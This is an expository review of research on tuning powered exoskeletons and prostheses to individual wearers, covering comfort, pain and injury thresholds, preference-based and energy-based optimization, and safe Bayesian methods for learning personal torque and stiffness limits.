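# Learning personal safety limits for assistive robots from sparse user feedback

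## What these devices adjust and what a personal safety limit is

A powered exoskeleton is a motorized frame worn over the body, most often on the legs, that pushes on the limbs as the wearer moves. A powered prosthesis replaces a missing limb and uses motors to drive an artificial knee, ankle or hand. People use these devices after a stroke, a spinal cord injury or an amputation, and some healthy people use exoskeletons to walk or lift with less effort. Engineers and clinicians try to adjust the settings of both devices to suit each wearer. This is risky because nobody knows exactly what a person will tolerate until they try a setting on that person. A personal safety limit is the boundary, for one user, between the settings a device may apply and those it may not. Learning the limit means locating that boundary from a small amount of feedback without hurting the user.

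### What the device does to the body

The hip exoskeleton in *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics* (2026) is fairly typical. It weighs 4.3 kg and has a motor for each hip, straps at the thigh, waist and torso, sensors for hip angle and thigh motion, and a backpack with a battery and a small computer. Its motors can apply up to 18 newton-metres (N·m) of torque, or turning force. One newton-metre is roughly the torque from a 100-gram weight at the end of a horizontal one-metre rod. The wearer feels this torque as pressure. If the thigh strap presses 40 cm below the hip joint, a torque of 12 N·m pushes the thigh with a force of 30 N, about the weight of three litres of water, and an opposing load acts on the pelvis.

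Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, also set the peak torque of their hip exoskeleton at 12 newton-metres. They put this at about 17% of the hip's own peak extension torque in walking, so a device like this helps someone who is already walking. Atalante, an exoskeleton made by Wandercraft for people with complete paralysis of the legs, instead has 12 powered joints and carries both legs through whole steps. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used it with three non-disabled people to map which gaits each of them liked and which felt unsafe. A leg prosthesis loads the residual limb through a socket.

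The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In their survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide it into a high-level part, which works out the torque or movement wanted at each moment, and a low-level part, which gets the motor to produce it. In Schäfer's experiment, force sensors in the treadmill detect each heel strike, the software uses the last five strides to estimate how far the current one has progressed, and the motors apply the torque that the chosen curve sets for that point. The load that reaches the leg can differ from what the motors apply, and two people at the same setting can receive different loads. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the soft interface between device and leg absorbed about 55% of the work during loading and returned most of it only during unloading.

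A setting is one combination of the controller's adjustable numbers, or parameters. The usual ones are:

- peak torque, the largest torque within a stride, in N·m or in N·m per kilogram of body mass
- peak time, the moment in the stride at which the peak comes, as a percentage of the time between two heel strikes of the same foot
- rise time and fall time, which say how long the torque takes to build up and to die away
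- stiffness, or how strongly the device pulls a joint back toward a target angle, as a spring would
- step length and step duration, in exoskeletons that do the walking themselves

For older adults with an ankle exoskeleton, the average best setting in *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* had a peak of 0.54 N·m per kilogram at 52% of the stride, a rise time of 27% and a fall time of 10%. Hip devices that push both forwards and backwards need more parameters, and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tunes six. A larger set of parameters is more likely to contain a good setting but takes longer to search, so designers fix the parameters they can. *A Gait-Conditioned Human-in-the-Loop Optimization Framework Based on Gait–Assistance–Response Relationship Model* fixes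 rise and fall times at 10% of the gait cycle each, on the grounds that they have little effect on how well the assistance works. They may still matter for comfort, because a torque that reaches the same peak in half the time pushes more abruptly. *Evaluation of controllers for augmentative hip exoskeletons* used pilot tests to choose both rise time and peak torque so that new users would not be uncomfortable.

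### Why somebody has to try the setting

The bioengineer Patrick Slade says in Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026) that a fixed controller might help one person and hinder another. Preferences differ widely even among similar people. Schäfer and colleagues let 11 healthy adults, with an average age of 23, adjust the timing of the torque with a thumbstick until it felt right, and their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. Atalante's three users all disliked the lowest values of pelvis roll and pitch (sideways and forward tilt) but disagreed about step length and duration.

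The benefit of fitting the setting to each person is less certain. In *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training* (2025), an algorithm appeared to arrive at a different set of stiffnesses for each person, but performance did not measurably change. Schäfer and colleagues moved single timings by up to 8% of a stride from each person's preferred value and found no significant change in the energy used for walking.

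The case for individual limits does not depend on the case for individual optima, though. In *Characterizing the comfort limits of forces*, Yandell, Ziemnicki and colleagues (2020) pulled on the shoulders, thighs and shanks of ten healthy adults with a force that grew by 50 N per cycle, and asked them to press an off-switch when they did not want it to go any higher. On the thigh, the median stopping force was 276 N for one participant and 1,147 N for another, so a load at the group's average would have been far too much for some participants. The average limits also rose by 20 to 35% from the first session to the fourth, depending on the body part. Similarly, first-time users of an exoskeleton in University of Michigan Robotics' *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* came to prefer more assistance as they gained experience.

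A good enough computer model of the wearer would make trials unnecessary. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024), in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, judged that simulations of muscle and bone could not yet predict how people respond to most robotic devices, mainly because the nervous system is so hard to model. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, have since used a simulated body to learn the timing of hip assistance for a range of walking speeds, then applied it to a real exoskeleton. They still needed wearers to choose the size of the torque by comparing settings in pairs, and size is probably more dangerous to get wrong than timing.

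Each such trial is an exposure, meaning one period in which a user experiences a setting, whether or not it turns out well. Exposures add up quickly. Schäfer's participants typically went through about 30 settings in 11 minutes, and one went through 111.

### Four meanings of "too much"

The injury threshold is the load that damages tissue, whether or not the user feels it. No single torque corresponds to this threshold, because the same force puts more pressure on a smaller patch of skin. *Characterization and Evaluation of Human–Exoskeleton Interaction Dynamics* notes that judging whether a contact is safe requires knowing its area as well as its force.

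The pain threshold is the pressure at which contact begins to hurt. Researchers also measure a higher pain tolerance threshold, at which pain becomes unbearable. The discomfort limit is the load or movement beyond which the user reports discomfort or feels unsafe, and Yandell's off-switch measures something close to it. Dislike alone doesn't mean the user has reached this limit. For Atalante's users, Li and colleagues defined a gait as "very bad" if it felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the user never wanted to repeat it, and only "bad" if the user disliked it without feeling unsafe or uncomfortable.

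As torque rises, we expect discomfort first, then pain, then injury, and safety practice for industrial robots relies on that order. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* explains that ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, bases its limits on bodily contact on the onset of pain. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, measured pain in 90 men on the stated assumption that it begins below the threshold of even mild injury. This is reasonable for a healthy worker and a brief bump. But people with damaged nerves are among the main users of exoskeletons, and they can be injured without feeling discomfort or pain first.

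It failed in *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a trial funded by the exoskeleton's maker. Forty people with paraplegia walked in two powered exoskeletons and an unpowered brace. One man broke a heel bone. He had no feeling in his legs and noticed only that one calf was warmer than the other in the late afternoon and that the ankle was bluish and swollen when he washed in the evening. The investigators could not establish when the break had happened or which device had caused it. Another participant developed pressure sores on both heels from new shoes that were too small and stiff, which a person with normal sensation would have taken off. The trial recorded no increase in pain in any participant.

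People can also feel afraid when a device isn't harming them. A wearer in *Sensemaking, adaptation and agency in human-exoskeleton synchrony* described the suit's backward pull and the need to lean much further forward against it as "a little scary". Leaning forward was the right response, even though it felt wrong. The fear had some basis, since this wearer had already fallen backwards off the measuring platform once. Schäfer's experiment shows more clearly that people can feel less in control without any measured harm. With the settings that participants had chosen for themselves, walking took 16.6% less energy than with the motors idle, yet their average score for feeling in control of their own movement fell from 0.80 to 0.49 out of 1.

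Fear should be treated separately from dislike because it can affect how a person moves. An expert in the same study of wearers observed that nervous users go stiff, and a stiff user moves badly in a machine designed for normal walking. Some fear is also justified. An interviewee in *Users with spinal cord injury experience of robotic Locomotor exoskeletons* never felt safe outdoors and worried about breaking a bone.

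The personal safety limit has to be based on different boundaries for different people. For a user with normal sensation, it can sensibly be set at the discomfort limit, below any outer limit the designers have fixed in advance. For a user who cannot feel the load, answers about comfort do not show where injury begins, so the limit has to come from measured loads and skin inspection. Dislike should guide the choice among permitted settings, because treating it as danger would rule out settings that might help.

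### Few answers, and a model to stretch them

Users can give only a limited number of answers before they tire. Sparse feedback means few answers, each carrying little information. In a pairwise preference, the user picks the better of two settings, which gives at most one bit of information. In an ordinal label, the user places one setting in one of a few ordered categories, such as very bad, bad, neutral or good. A label from four categories gives at most two bits. A press of a stop button is even sparser feedback.

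A user who prefers 8 N·m to 10 N·m may find both fine or both intolerable, so comparisons alone cannot place a safety limit. Labels can place one, though with some noise. Li and colleagues expected labels to be less consistent than preferences, because a user has to remember all earlier gaits to apply the categories evenly. Their participants labelled 30 of the 1,750 possible gaits in the learning phase, so labels for the rest have to be inferred.

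A hypothetical user weighs 70 kg and has weak hip muscles but normal feeling in her legs. Her hip exoskeleton can deliver up to 18 N·m. Her therapist wants to raise the peak torque in steps, starting at 6 N·m, without changing the timing. This is a modest start, since pilot tests with new users in *Evaluation of controllers for augmentative hip exoskeletons* arrived at a hip extension torque equivalent to about 9.5 N·m at her weight. After each short walk, she gives one of the four labels.

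A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function at untried points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. For this user, the model can be drawn as a chart with peak torque on the horizontal axis, from 6 to 18 N·m, and acceptability to her on the vertical axis. A dashed horizontal line marks the lowest acceptable level. She has walked at 6, 7 and 8 N·m and rated them good, good and neutral. The prediction is a curve that passes close to those ratings, and a shaded band around it shows the uncertainty. The band is narrow between 6 and 8 N·m, somewhat wider at 9, and covers most of the chart's height at 15, because her ratings so far rule out almost nothing there.

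The safe set consists of the torques where even the bottom edge of the band lies above the dashed line, perhaps everything up to 9 N·m. If she walks at 9 and calls it good, the band narrows at 10, and 10 may join the set. This assumes that neighbouring torques feel similar. If the thigh strap starts to slip and dig in at 9.5 N·m, the band will be wrong near the edge of the safe set, where an error could let in an unsafe torque.

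Bayesian optimization uses such a model to choose which setting to try next. It favours settings where the curve is high or the band is wide, tries one, updates the curve and band with the result, and repeats. Without a safety constraint, it might well jump to 15 N·m, since an excellent setting could be there. The safe versions choose only from the safe set. Li and colleagues were more permissive with Atalante and excluded a gait only once the top edge of the band had dropped below the line, because they considered an occasional bad gait tolerable in their case.

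### The problem in symbols

With x for a setting, the task is to

maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≥ h.

Here f(x) is how good the setting x is, g(x) is how safe it is for this user, and h is the threshold g must not fall below. For the invented user, x is peak torque, f is how much she likes the assistance, g is how acceptable her labels show it to be, and h is the line between "very bad" and "bad". *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets up the problem this way with h at zero, and *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses the letter h for the threshold. Both f and g are unknown at first, and each trial gives only a noisy reading of them.

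An engineer who crosses h while tuning a laboratory robot this way may break a part, but with an assistive robot, every test of g puts a person at risk. Because observations are noisy, the methods can guarantee safety only with high probability, as *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) acknowledges. The guarantee also covers only g. If g comes from a user's labels, it measures comfort, and the labels of a user with a numb foot could stay well above h while a heel bone breaks.

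The search also needs a safe seed, which is one or more settings that everyone accepts as safe before learning begins. For the invented user, that is 6 N·m. The search can reach only settings connected to the seed by a chain of acceptable ones, so it can realistically aim only for the best reachable setting, which may be worse than the best one overall. Suppose that 11 N·m is too much for her at the present timing, but 13 N·m would suit her well if the peak came slightly later. A search that varies only the torque will stop short of 11 N·m and miss the 13 N·m setting.

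## How exoskeletons have been tuned to individual users

Tuning an exoskeleton requires a measure of how well each setting suits the wearer. Early studies used the energy spent on walking, estimated from the wearer's breath. More recently, several groups have asked wearers which setting they prefer, which is much quicker. Both kinds of study look for a person's best setting, and hardly any try to find the limit of what the person tolerates. They still provide some evidence about limits, mostly in their descriptions of how many settings people tried, what bounds the experimenters set by hand, and what they did when somebody was uncomfortable.

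### Tuning for energy cost

Human-in-the-loop optimization means repeatedly changing a device's settings according to the measured or reported response of the person wearing it. When the response is energy cost, the wearer breathes through a mask that measures oxygen and carbon dioxide. The difficulty is that breathing reacts slowly to a change in effort. Kim, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters*, put the conventional requirement at four to six minutes of walking per setting. Researchers save time by fitting a curve to the first breaths and predicting where it will level off. In its simplest form the curve is

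r(t) = c + (r₀ − c) · e^(−t/τ),

where r₀ is the reading when the setting changes, c is the level it is heading for, and τ is a time constant, which Kim and colleagues set at 42 seconds. Twenty seconds after a change, the reading has covered only 38% of the distance to its new level. After two minutes it has covered 94%, which is why energy-based tuning usually spends about two minutes on each setting.

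In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tuned four parameters of an ankle exoskeleton with an evolutionary search, which tries a batch of settings, ranks them by how much energy the wearer uses and draws the next batch from around the better ones. Their two-minute estimates of energy use came within about 4% of a six-minute average, according to *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* by Lakmazaheri and colleagues (2024). But the wearer has to walk through a whole batch before the search can update its settings. Later studies needed about 130 minutes of walking to settle on ankle parameters for younger adults.

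Kim and colleagues tested whether Bayesian optimization would need fewer trials. Nine healthy people walked to a metronome, without wearing an exoskeleton, while the algorithm changed the beat to find the step frequency at which they used the least energy. It converged in 12 minutes on average, faster than gradient descent, which tries a slightly slower and a slightly faster beat and then moves toward the one that takes less energy. They excluded one participant from the analysis whose gradient-descent search had diverged, perhaps because of fatigue. The algorithm tuned only one parameter, and a metronome, unlike an exoskeleton, cannot apply too much force to the leg.

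The same laboratory then moved to a soft exosuit, a textile garment in which cables pull on the hip. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018) tuned two parameters over 20 trials. The protocol took about 44 minutes, an estimate based on Schäfer and colleagues' 10.9-minute tuning, which took a quarter as long. Ding's search settled after roughly half of those 44 minutes.

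In a 2019 pilot study, *Bayesian Optimization of Soft Exosuits Using a Metabolic Estimator Stopping Process*, Kim, Liu and colleagues extended the method to six parameters of hip assistance and tested it on two healthy men who were already familiar with the suit. After each breath, the software compared the estimated energy use of the current setting with that of the best setting so far, and stopped testing the current one if it was clearly worse. One man tried 37 settings in under an hour, 17 of them cut short, and the other tried 27, with 8 cut short. Walking with the tuned suit took 35% less energy than walking without it for the first man and 7% less for the second. A fixed generic profile reduced the first man's energy use by 29% and increased the second man's by 4%.

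The experimenters kept the peak force between 50 and 250 N, based on the hip's natural torque and the limits of the hardware. The search chose 223 N for the first man, near the top of that range. Their stopping rule would be useful in a search for safety limits because it gets people out of bad settings early, but it responds only to the energy the wearer uses. If a strap had hurt the wearer while saving him energy, it would have kept pulling until he spoke up or the trial ended.

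In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) tuned a portable ankle exoskeleton outside the laboratory, using wearable sensors instead of the breathing mask. Tuning took one hour of ordinary walking in public, split into many short bouts. The method did as well as laboratory tuning and was four times faster. A model trained beforehand on other data used joint movement to estimate which of two settings was better. Liu and colleagues' survey lists the method as preference-based, but it did not use the wearer's opinion.

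Long tuning times also affect who takes part. The three able-bodied participants in *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* each had more than 70 hours of earlier tuning. People tolerate more force with practice, so what these three found comfortable would be a poor guide for a first-time user.

### Letting the wearer choose

People can feel a change in torque within a few strides, so a search based on preference does not have to wait for the user's breathing to settle. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham and colleagues (2022) let people adjust the size and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's peak torque without showing them the values. Schäfer and colleagues report that the participants reliably returned to the same preferred settings. In the first block, participants tried an average of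 25.6 settings for about five seconds each, and they were told to take at least three steps before changing anything. Ingraham and colleagues did not measure energy use.

Schäfer's experiment added that measurement. The participants, none of whom had worn an exoskeleton before, first walked for about five minutes while the torque rose gradually from zero. They then tuned four timings: the two moments when the torque changes direction and the two when it peaks. A screen showed the torque curve as they edited it, and the exoskeleton applied their changes only when they clicked the thumbstick. They spent an average of 18.7 seconds on each setting, and the slowest participant finished in 16.2 minutes. Walking with the exoskeleton's assistance took 16.6% less energy than walking with its motors idle. Compared with walking without the device, the estimated saving is 13.1%, because the device adds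 weight.

The peak torque was fixed at 12 N·m, however, so nobody explored the setting most closely tied to force. A badly timed torque pushes against the leg and could upset someone's balance, but these participants could not raise the torque above 12 N·m. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if they could turn up the force.

The experimenters also required neighbouring timings to be 10 to 40% of a stride apart. They give technical feasibility as the reason, but the rule also helps comfort. A stride took about one second, so the torque took at least about a tenth of a second to rise from zero to its peak.

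The participants did not search very thoroughly. They changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some moved a timing in only one direction, although they were told to try the whole range. Schäfer and colleagues therefore recommend more guidance from an algorithm. However, making small changes to one timing at a time has some safety advantage. Someone who changes one timing by an average of 4% of a stride is unlikely to reach a setting very different from the last one, whereas an algorithm can change every parameter at once.

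In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons using sample efficient active learning*, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm trained on other people's preferences to propose two settings at a time. The wearer switched between them as often as necessary before picking one. Liu and colleagues list 50 iterations for this study's four parameters, or about 100 exposures if each iteration was one comparison. In *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit*, Arens and colleagues (2025) needed only 12 iterations, for two parameters. Their method incorporated knowledge of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a setting that a user can reliably detect, presumably to avoid asking about settings that feel the same. The CoSpar and LineCoSpar algorithms had already used comparisons to tune whole gaits on the Atalante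 exoskeleton.

In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) tried to learn each user's preferences without training on data from other people. Eight healthy participants made 12 comparisons each. In each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one torque profile, 5 seconds with no assistance and 20 seconds with another profile, then said which they preferred. Each participant therefore had 24 exposures, totaling eight minutes of assisted walking. The software drew the profiles from 40 random combinations of six parameters and scored each profile as a weighted sum of its parameters, adjusting the weights after every answer.

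The experimenters limited the peak torque to between 5 and 8 N·m, although the motors could deliver 32, because they worried that odd timings at high torque might cause discomfort or a marching gait. The narrow range also hides a weakness in the scoring, which uses a weighted sum. If 7 N·m scores higher than 6, then 8 scores higher still, and so does 20. Only the upper bound keeps the model from favoring too much torque. The experimenters name the linear score as a limitation.

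Liu and colleagues (2026) also tuned six parameters, which set the size and timing of the torque at three points of the stride. Five healthy adults, all familiar with the exoskeleton, made 20 comparisons per run. With a short validation phase, a run took about 20 minutes. The model gives every setting x a hidden score f(x) and assumes that

P(user prefers A to B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2·σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the user's answers. With their σ of 0.1, a setting that scores 0.1 higher than its rival should win about 76% of the time. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, which is why comparisons alone cannot place a safety limit.

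To keep the user safe, the experimenters limit the search to a range they choose for each parameter at the start. The software moves any proposal outside this "safe region" back to its edge. For torque, they took 15% of the hip's natural range of about ±100 N·m, because interaction torques are typically about that fraction of the body's own. The resulting limit of about ±15 N·m is sensible for a helping push, but it is not based on a test of what these five people could tolerate.

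### Whether preference can replace measurement

When Liu's participants compared their tuned profile with a random one, they chose the tuned profile 90.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that they preferred the result to an arbitrary setting, which is a fairly easy test to pass. They also chose it less often when the random profile resembled it. Ramella and colleagues set a harder test by comparing each person's favourite with an altered version of it. Four of the eight participants failed this test when the rise time was altered. Preference may therefore be a weak guide to how abruptly torque should build up, in which case designers would have to decide that some other way.

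Settings tuned to users' preferences agree fairly well with physiological measurements. The energy saving that Schäfer and colleagues estimate is in the middle of the range for hip exoskeletons, including those tuned by energy use. Their participants' average preferred timings for the start and peak of the backward push on the thigh were within about 1% of a stride of the timings that energy-based searches had found for other people. In two of Liu's participants, muscle activation was 19 to 23% higher with random profiles than with preferred ones. Ramella's participants consistently picked profiles in which the motors did less work against the leg's movement.

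This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Schäfer and colleagues told people to find the preferred setting "that reduces walking effort", which was partly a request for an energy optimum. They also compared their participants with different people using different devices. A better test would tune a device to the same people twice, once from breath measurements and once from their preferences, and let the torque vary. None of these three preference studies did that.

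Preferred settings also clearly differ from energy-optimal ones in some cases. Schäfer's participants preferred the switch from backward to forward push to come 5.5% of a stride later than the energy optimum in Ding's study, and nearly 12% later than the optimum in another energy-based study. If they had found their own energy minimum, shifting a timing in either direction should have raised their energy use, but no such pattern appeared. Energy use may be nearly flat around the preferred timings, or people may also have been weighing comfort. Either would explain why people cared about timings that made no measurable difference to their breathing. People also trade energy for other things. One older adult in Lakmazaheri's study walked faster but used more energy with nearly all of the 96 settings tried.

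User preference looks like a reasonable substitute for measuring energy use with a breathing mask when choosing the timing of a modest torque for a healthy young adult. It takes minutes instead of hours, and a slightly different choice of timing seems to waste little energy. There is much less evidence for using preference to set the size of the torque. Ingraham's participants tuned it, but without energy measurements, and Ramella's had only 3 N·m to choose from.

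Neither kind of measurement shows what happens to the tissue. A person can save energy while a strap bruises the thigh, and 20 seconds is too short to notice chafing that develops over an hour. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that a single physiological measure also misses fatigue, balance and comfort, which is a good reason to ask the user as well. But comfort ratings depend on more than the setting. In the pilot study *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, healthy participants generally rated whichever gait pattern they experienced last as more comfortable and natural than the first. The experimenters attributed this to participants getting used to the robot. If the same thing happens when users compare two settings, the comparison will be biased toward the second.

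### What happened when people were uncomfortable

Among these studies, Lakmazaheri and colleagues treated discomfort most carefully, in work with ten healthy adults over 65. In the first session, participants tried four torque curves with different timings. Each curve began at a third of a generic torque and grew in steps until the participant said that any more would be uncomfortable, or until it reached one and a half times the generic torque or 60 N·m. The generic torque was 0.54 N·m per kilogram, so for a 70 kg person each curve started at 12.6 N·m and could not exceed 56.7 N·m. The highest torque a person tolerated became the upper limit of that person's search. The search began at the generic torque or at two thirds of the personal limit, whichever was lower.

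Over the next four sessions, with rest days in between, participants walked for two minutes in each of 96 settings, 192 minutes in total. They could skip any setting they found uncomfortable, and occasionally did. Two participants had toe discomfort when the device pointed the foot further down, probably because their toes were near the end of their range of motion. One had a mild ankle ache and knee pain after a session, which went away after a day's rest. Others found it hard to get used to sharing control of their walking with a machine. The experimenters invited complaints but did not formally assess discomfort, so participants may have had more than they reported.

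These complaints show where a torque limit falls short. The toe trouble came from the angle of the foot, which depends on how the person moves as well as on the torque. The knee pain came after the session, when it was too late to skip a setting. A skipped setting is direct evidence of where someone's limit lies, but the search had no model of that limit to update.

When the average torque of a batch came within 3 N·m of the personal limit, the experimenters raised the limit by 3 N·m, up to the fixed maximum of 60 N·m, to allow for growing comfort with the device. But the search moved toward high torques because they had improved speed or energy use, which does not show that the person felt more comfortable. After an increase, participants had to rely on their right to skip. It would have been safer to ask the person again before raising the limit.

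These procedures would treat the hypothetical user from the previous section differently. Her therapist wants to raise her peak torque, and she has rated 8 N·m as neutral. Schäfer's procedure would leave the torque alone. Ramella's would stop at 8 N·m, where she already is. Liu's could raise it to around 15 N·m in the first few comparisons, because it doesn't require small steps. Lakmazaheri's would raise the torque gradually until she asked for no more, which is close to what the therapist has in mind. However, an automatic rise of 3 N·m, about 7% of the generic ankle torque for the average participant in that study, would be a third of the maximum for a woman whose hip limit turned out to be 9 N·m.

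The table sets out how the studies that give these details dealt with the matter.

| Study | Who took part | Exposures per person during tuning | Bounds set by hand | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, six-parameter exosuit | 2 healthy men, experienced | 27 and 37 | Peak force 50–250 N; limits on timing and curve shape | Early stopping for high energy cost only |
| Lakmazaheri and colleagues, ankle | 10 healthy adults over 65, new to exoskeletons | Up to 96, two minutes each | Torque 10–60 N·m; ranges for three timings | Personal torque limit; right to skip |
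| Schäfer and colleagues, hip | 11 healthy young adults, new to exoskeletons | 16–111, median 30.5 | Torque fixed at 12 N·m; gaps between timings | No stop rule reported; users could change the setting at any time |
| Ramella and colleagues, hip | 8 healthy young adults | 24, 20 seconds each | Torque 5–8 N·m; ranges for four timings | Low torque range chosen to prevent it |
| Liu and colleagues, hip | 5 healthy young adults, experienced | 40 per run, at three speeds | Preset range for each of six parameters | Breaks against fatigue |

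The number of exposures is only a rough guide to what the body goes through. Lakmazaheri's participants took nearly 120 strides per leg in two minutes, while Schäfer's took about 20 per leg before changing the setting. Short exposures strain tissue less, but they also leave less time for problems that develop slowly to appear.

The count also excludes trials run after tuning. To measure energy use around the preferred setting, Schäfer and colleagues had each participant walk with 16 shifted timings for four and a half minutes each. Each participant therefore spent 72 minutes on settings they had not chosen, compared with 11 minutes of tuning. In Ramella's validation, the altered profiles changed the peak torque by 2 N·m in a range only 3 N·m wide. Someone who preferred 7 N·m could have walked at 9 N·m, above the bound meant to guarantee comfort. Any hand-set bound ought to cover the validation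 trials as well as the search.

The five studies in the table and the study of expert users tested devices on 39 people, none of whom had a walking impairment. Lakmazaheri and colleagues excluded older adults with orthopaedic or cardiovascular conditions and describe their participants as highly active. Even so, these participants were still adapting after about four hours. Their step rate variability remained 42% above normal, and the experimenters estimated that they would have needed 797 minutes to return to normal, compared with 229 for younger adults. A comfort limit measured in the first session may therefore be out of date by the last session.

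Liu and colleagues note in their survey that tiredness is a practical obstacle to repeating such protocols with patients. Loss of sensation is a more serious obstacle, because all these procedures rely on the wearer to notice that something is wrong.

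## How prostheses have been tuned to individual users

People with a leg prosthesis cannot feel the joint it replaces, so they have to infer what an artificial ankle is doing from the movement of the knee and hip and from pressure in the socket, the rigid cup that holds the residual limb. The socket also carries the body's weight at every step, so a bad setting can damage skin as well as feel wrong. Someone whose powered knee bends too early may fall, whereas an exoskeleton wearer still has their own knee to stand on if the motors move incorrectly. Even without experimental settings, people with amputations fall more often than others and list socket discomfort as a major limitation, as Welker, Voloshina and colleagues note in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (2021).

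### Tuning by hand

Many powered knees use impedance control, in which the motor imitates a spring and a damper. In the version that Li, Wen and colleagues (2020) tuned in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, the knee torque is

τ = K(θₑ − θ) − Cω,

where θ is the knee angle, ω is how fast it is changing, K is the stiffness, θₑ is the angle the spring pulls toward and C is the damping. The controller divides a stride into four phases, because the knee bends and straightens once with the foot on the ground and once with it in the air. Each phase has its own K, θₑ and C, so level walking alone takes 12 numbers.

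To tune a prosthesis, a prosthetist watches the user walk, asks how it feels, makes an adjustment and watches again. Users rarely describe problems in engineering terms. *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020) gives the example of a user who feels as if they are "walking uphill", which the prosthetist has to recognise as a sign that the ankle is too stiff.

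Estimates of how long it takes to tune a prosthesis to one user vary widely. *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, 2026) cites a procedure for a powered knee and ankle that took up to five hours to adjust the 24 parameters, out of 140, that needed tuning for each user. *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (Le, Posh and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer procedure that takes about 20 minutes and 8 to 13 rounds. Manufacturers also hide most parameters from the prosthetist. Össur's Power Knee lets the prosthetist adjust four: the knee angle at the start of stance, how far the knee bends under load, how it starts to swing, and how far it bends during the swing.

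Users of unpowered prosthetic feet may not get to compare different feet. The seven prosthetists in Shepherd and Rouse's study said they tried only one foot on 84% of patients eligible for a new one.

### Letting the user choose the stiffness

In *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*, Shepherd, Azocar and colleagues (2018) gave eight people with below-knee amputations a prosthetic ankle whose stiffness they could adjust with an unmarked dial while walking on a treadmill. Their first choice of stiffness took about 10 minutes, and later choices took less. After each choice, the experimenters raised or lowered the stiffness by 25% and asked the participant to choose again. On average, the standard deviation of a participant's five choices was 14.2% of their mean. In a second test, participants could tell whether the ankle had become stiffer or softer three times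 out of four when the stiffness changed by 7.7%.

The experimenters took two precautions that a search for safety limits could copy. They changed the ankle's stiffness only while the foot was in the air. In the second test, they also reshuffled the settings until no two consecutive settings differed by more than 25%, to avoid unbalancing participants.

Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) repeated the dial method with seven people at three walking speeds in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*. Preferred stiffness had no clear relation to body mass, although manufacturers recommend prosthetic feet partly by weight. Energy use barely changed between 30% below and 30% above the preferred stiffness. Of the 25 measures of movement and load, only the similarity between the two ankles' movements was best near the preferred stiffness. Six of the seven people wanted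 the softest ankle at their normal speed and a stiffer one when walking slower or faster, so a limit found at one speed may be wrong at another.

Both teams encouraged participants to turn the dial until the ankle felt uncomfortably stiff or soft. Participants were in effect looking for two discomfort limits, but the experimenters wanted to find the preferred stiffness between them.

Shepherd and Rouse compared users' preferences with prosthetists'. Seven users walked along a 10-metre walkway and back three times at each of 13 ankle stiffness levels, while several prosthetists watched. After each walk, everyone indicated, without conferring, whether the ankle should be stiffer or softer. On average, the prosthetists preferred the ankle 26% stiffer than the users did, and for two of the users the gap was 40 to 50%. The prosthetists were also much less consistent, with a variation of 23% compared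 with the users' 5.6%. The users' consistency doesn't show that they were right, because a user can consistently prefer an ankle that does harm over the years, and the experiment didn't measure long-term harm.

Each user then worked with one prosthetist to agree on a stiffness. The agreed value was not consistently closer to the user's choice or the prosthetist's. One user, who had chosen very consistently when alone, moved a long way toward the prosthetist's choice and later explained that the prosthetist possibly knew what would be best in the long term. Users may give a clinician a different answer than they would give in private, which matters if software treats that answer as a measure of what the user feels.

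All three experiments used an ankle that works as a spring and cannot add energy. There is much less evidence about how users would set the power of a motorized ankle. In *Greater than recommended stiffness and power setting*, Tacca, Colvin and Grabowski (2024) studied a powered ankle with adjustable power, but the users did not choose the settings. *Walking Ankle Biomechanics of Individuals With Transtibial Amputations* is more relevant because its participants controlled a powered ankle with signals from their leg muscles. After about five hours of practice, they preferred it to their passive prosthesis and used less peak power than it could deliver. They may have wanted only a moderate push, or they may not have learned how to produce a stronger one.

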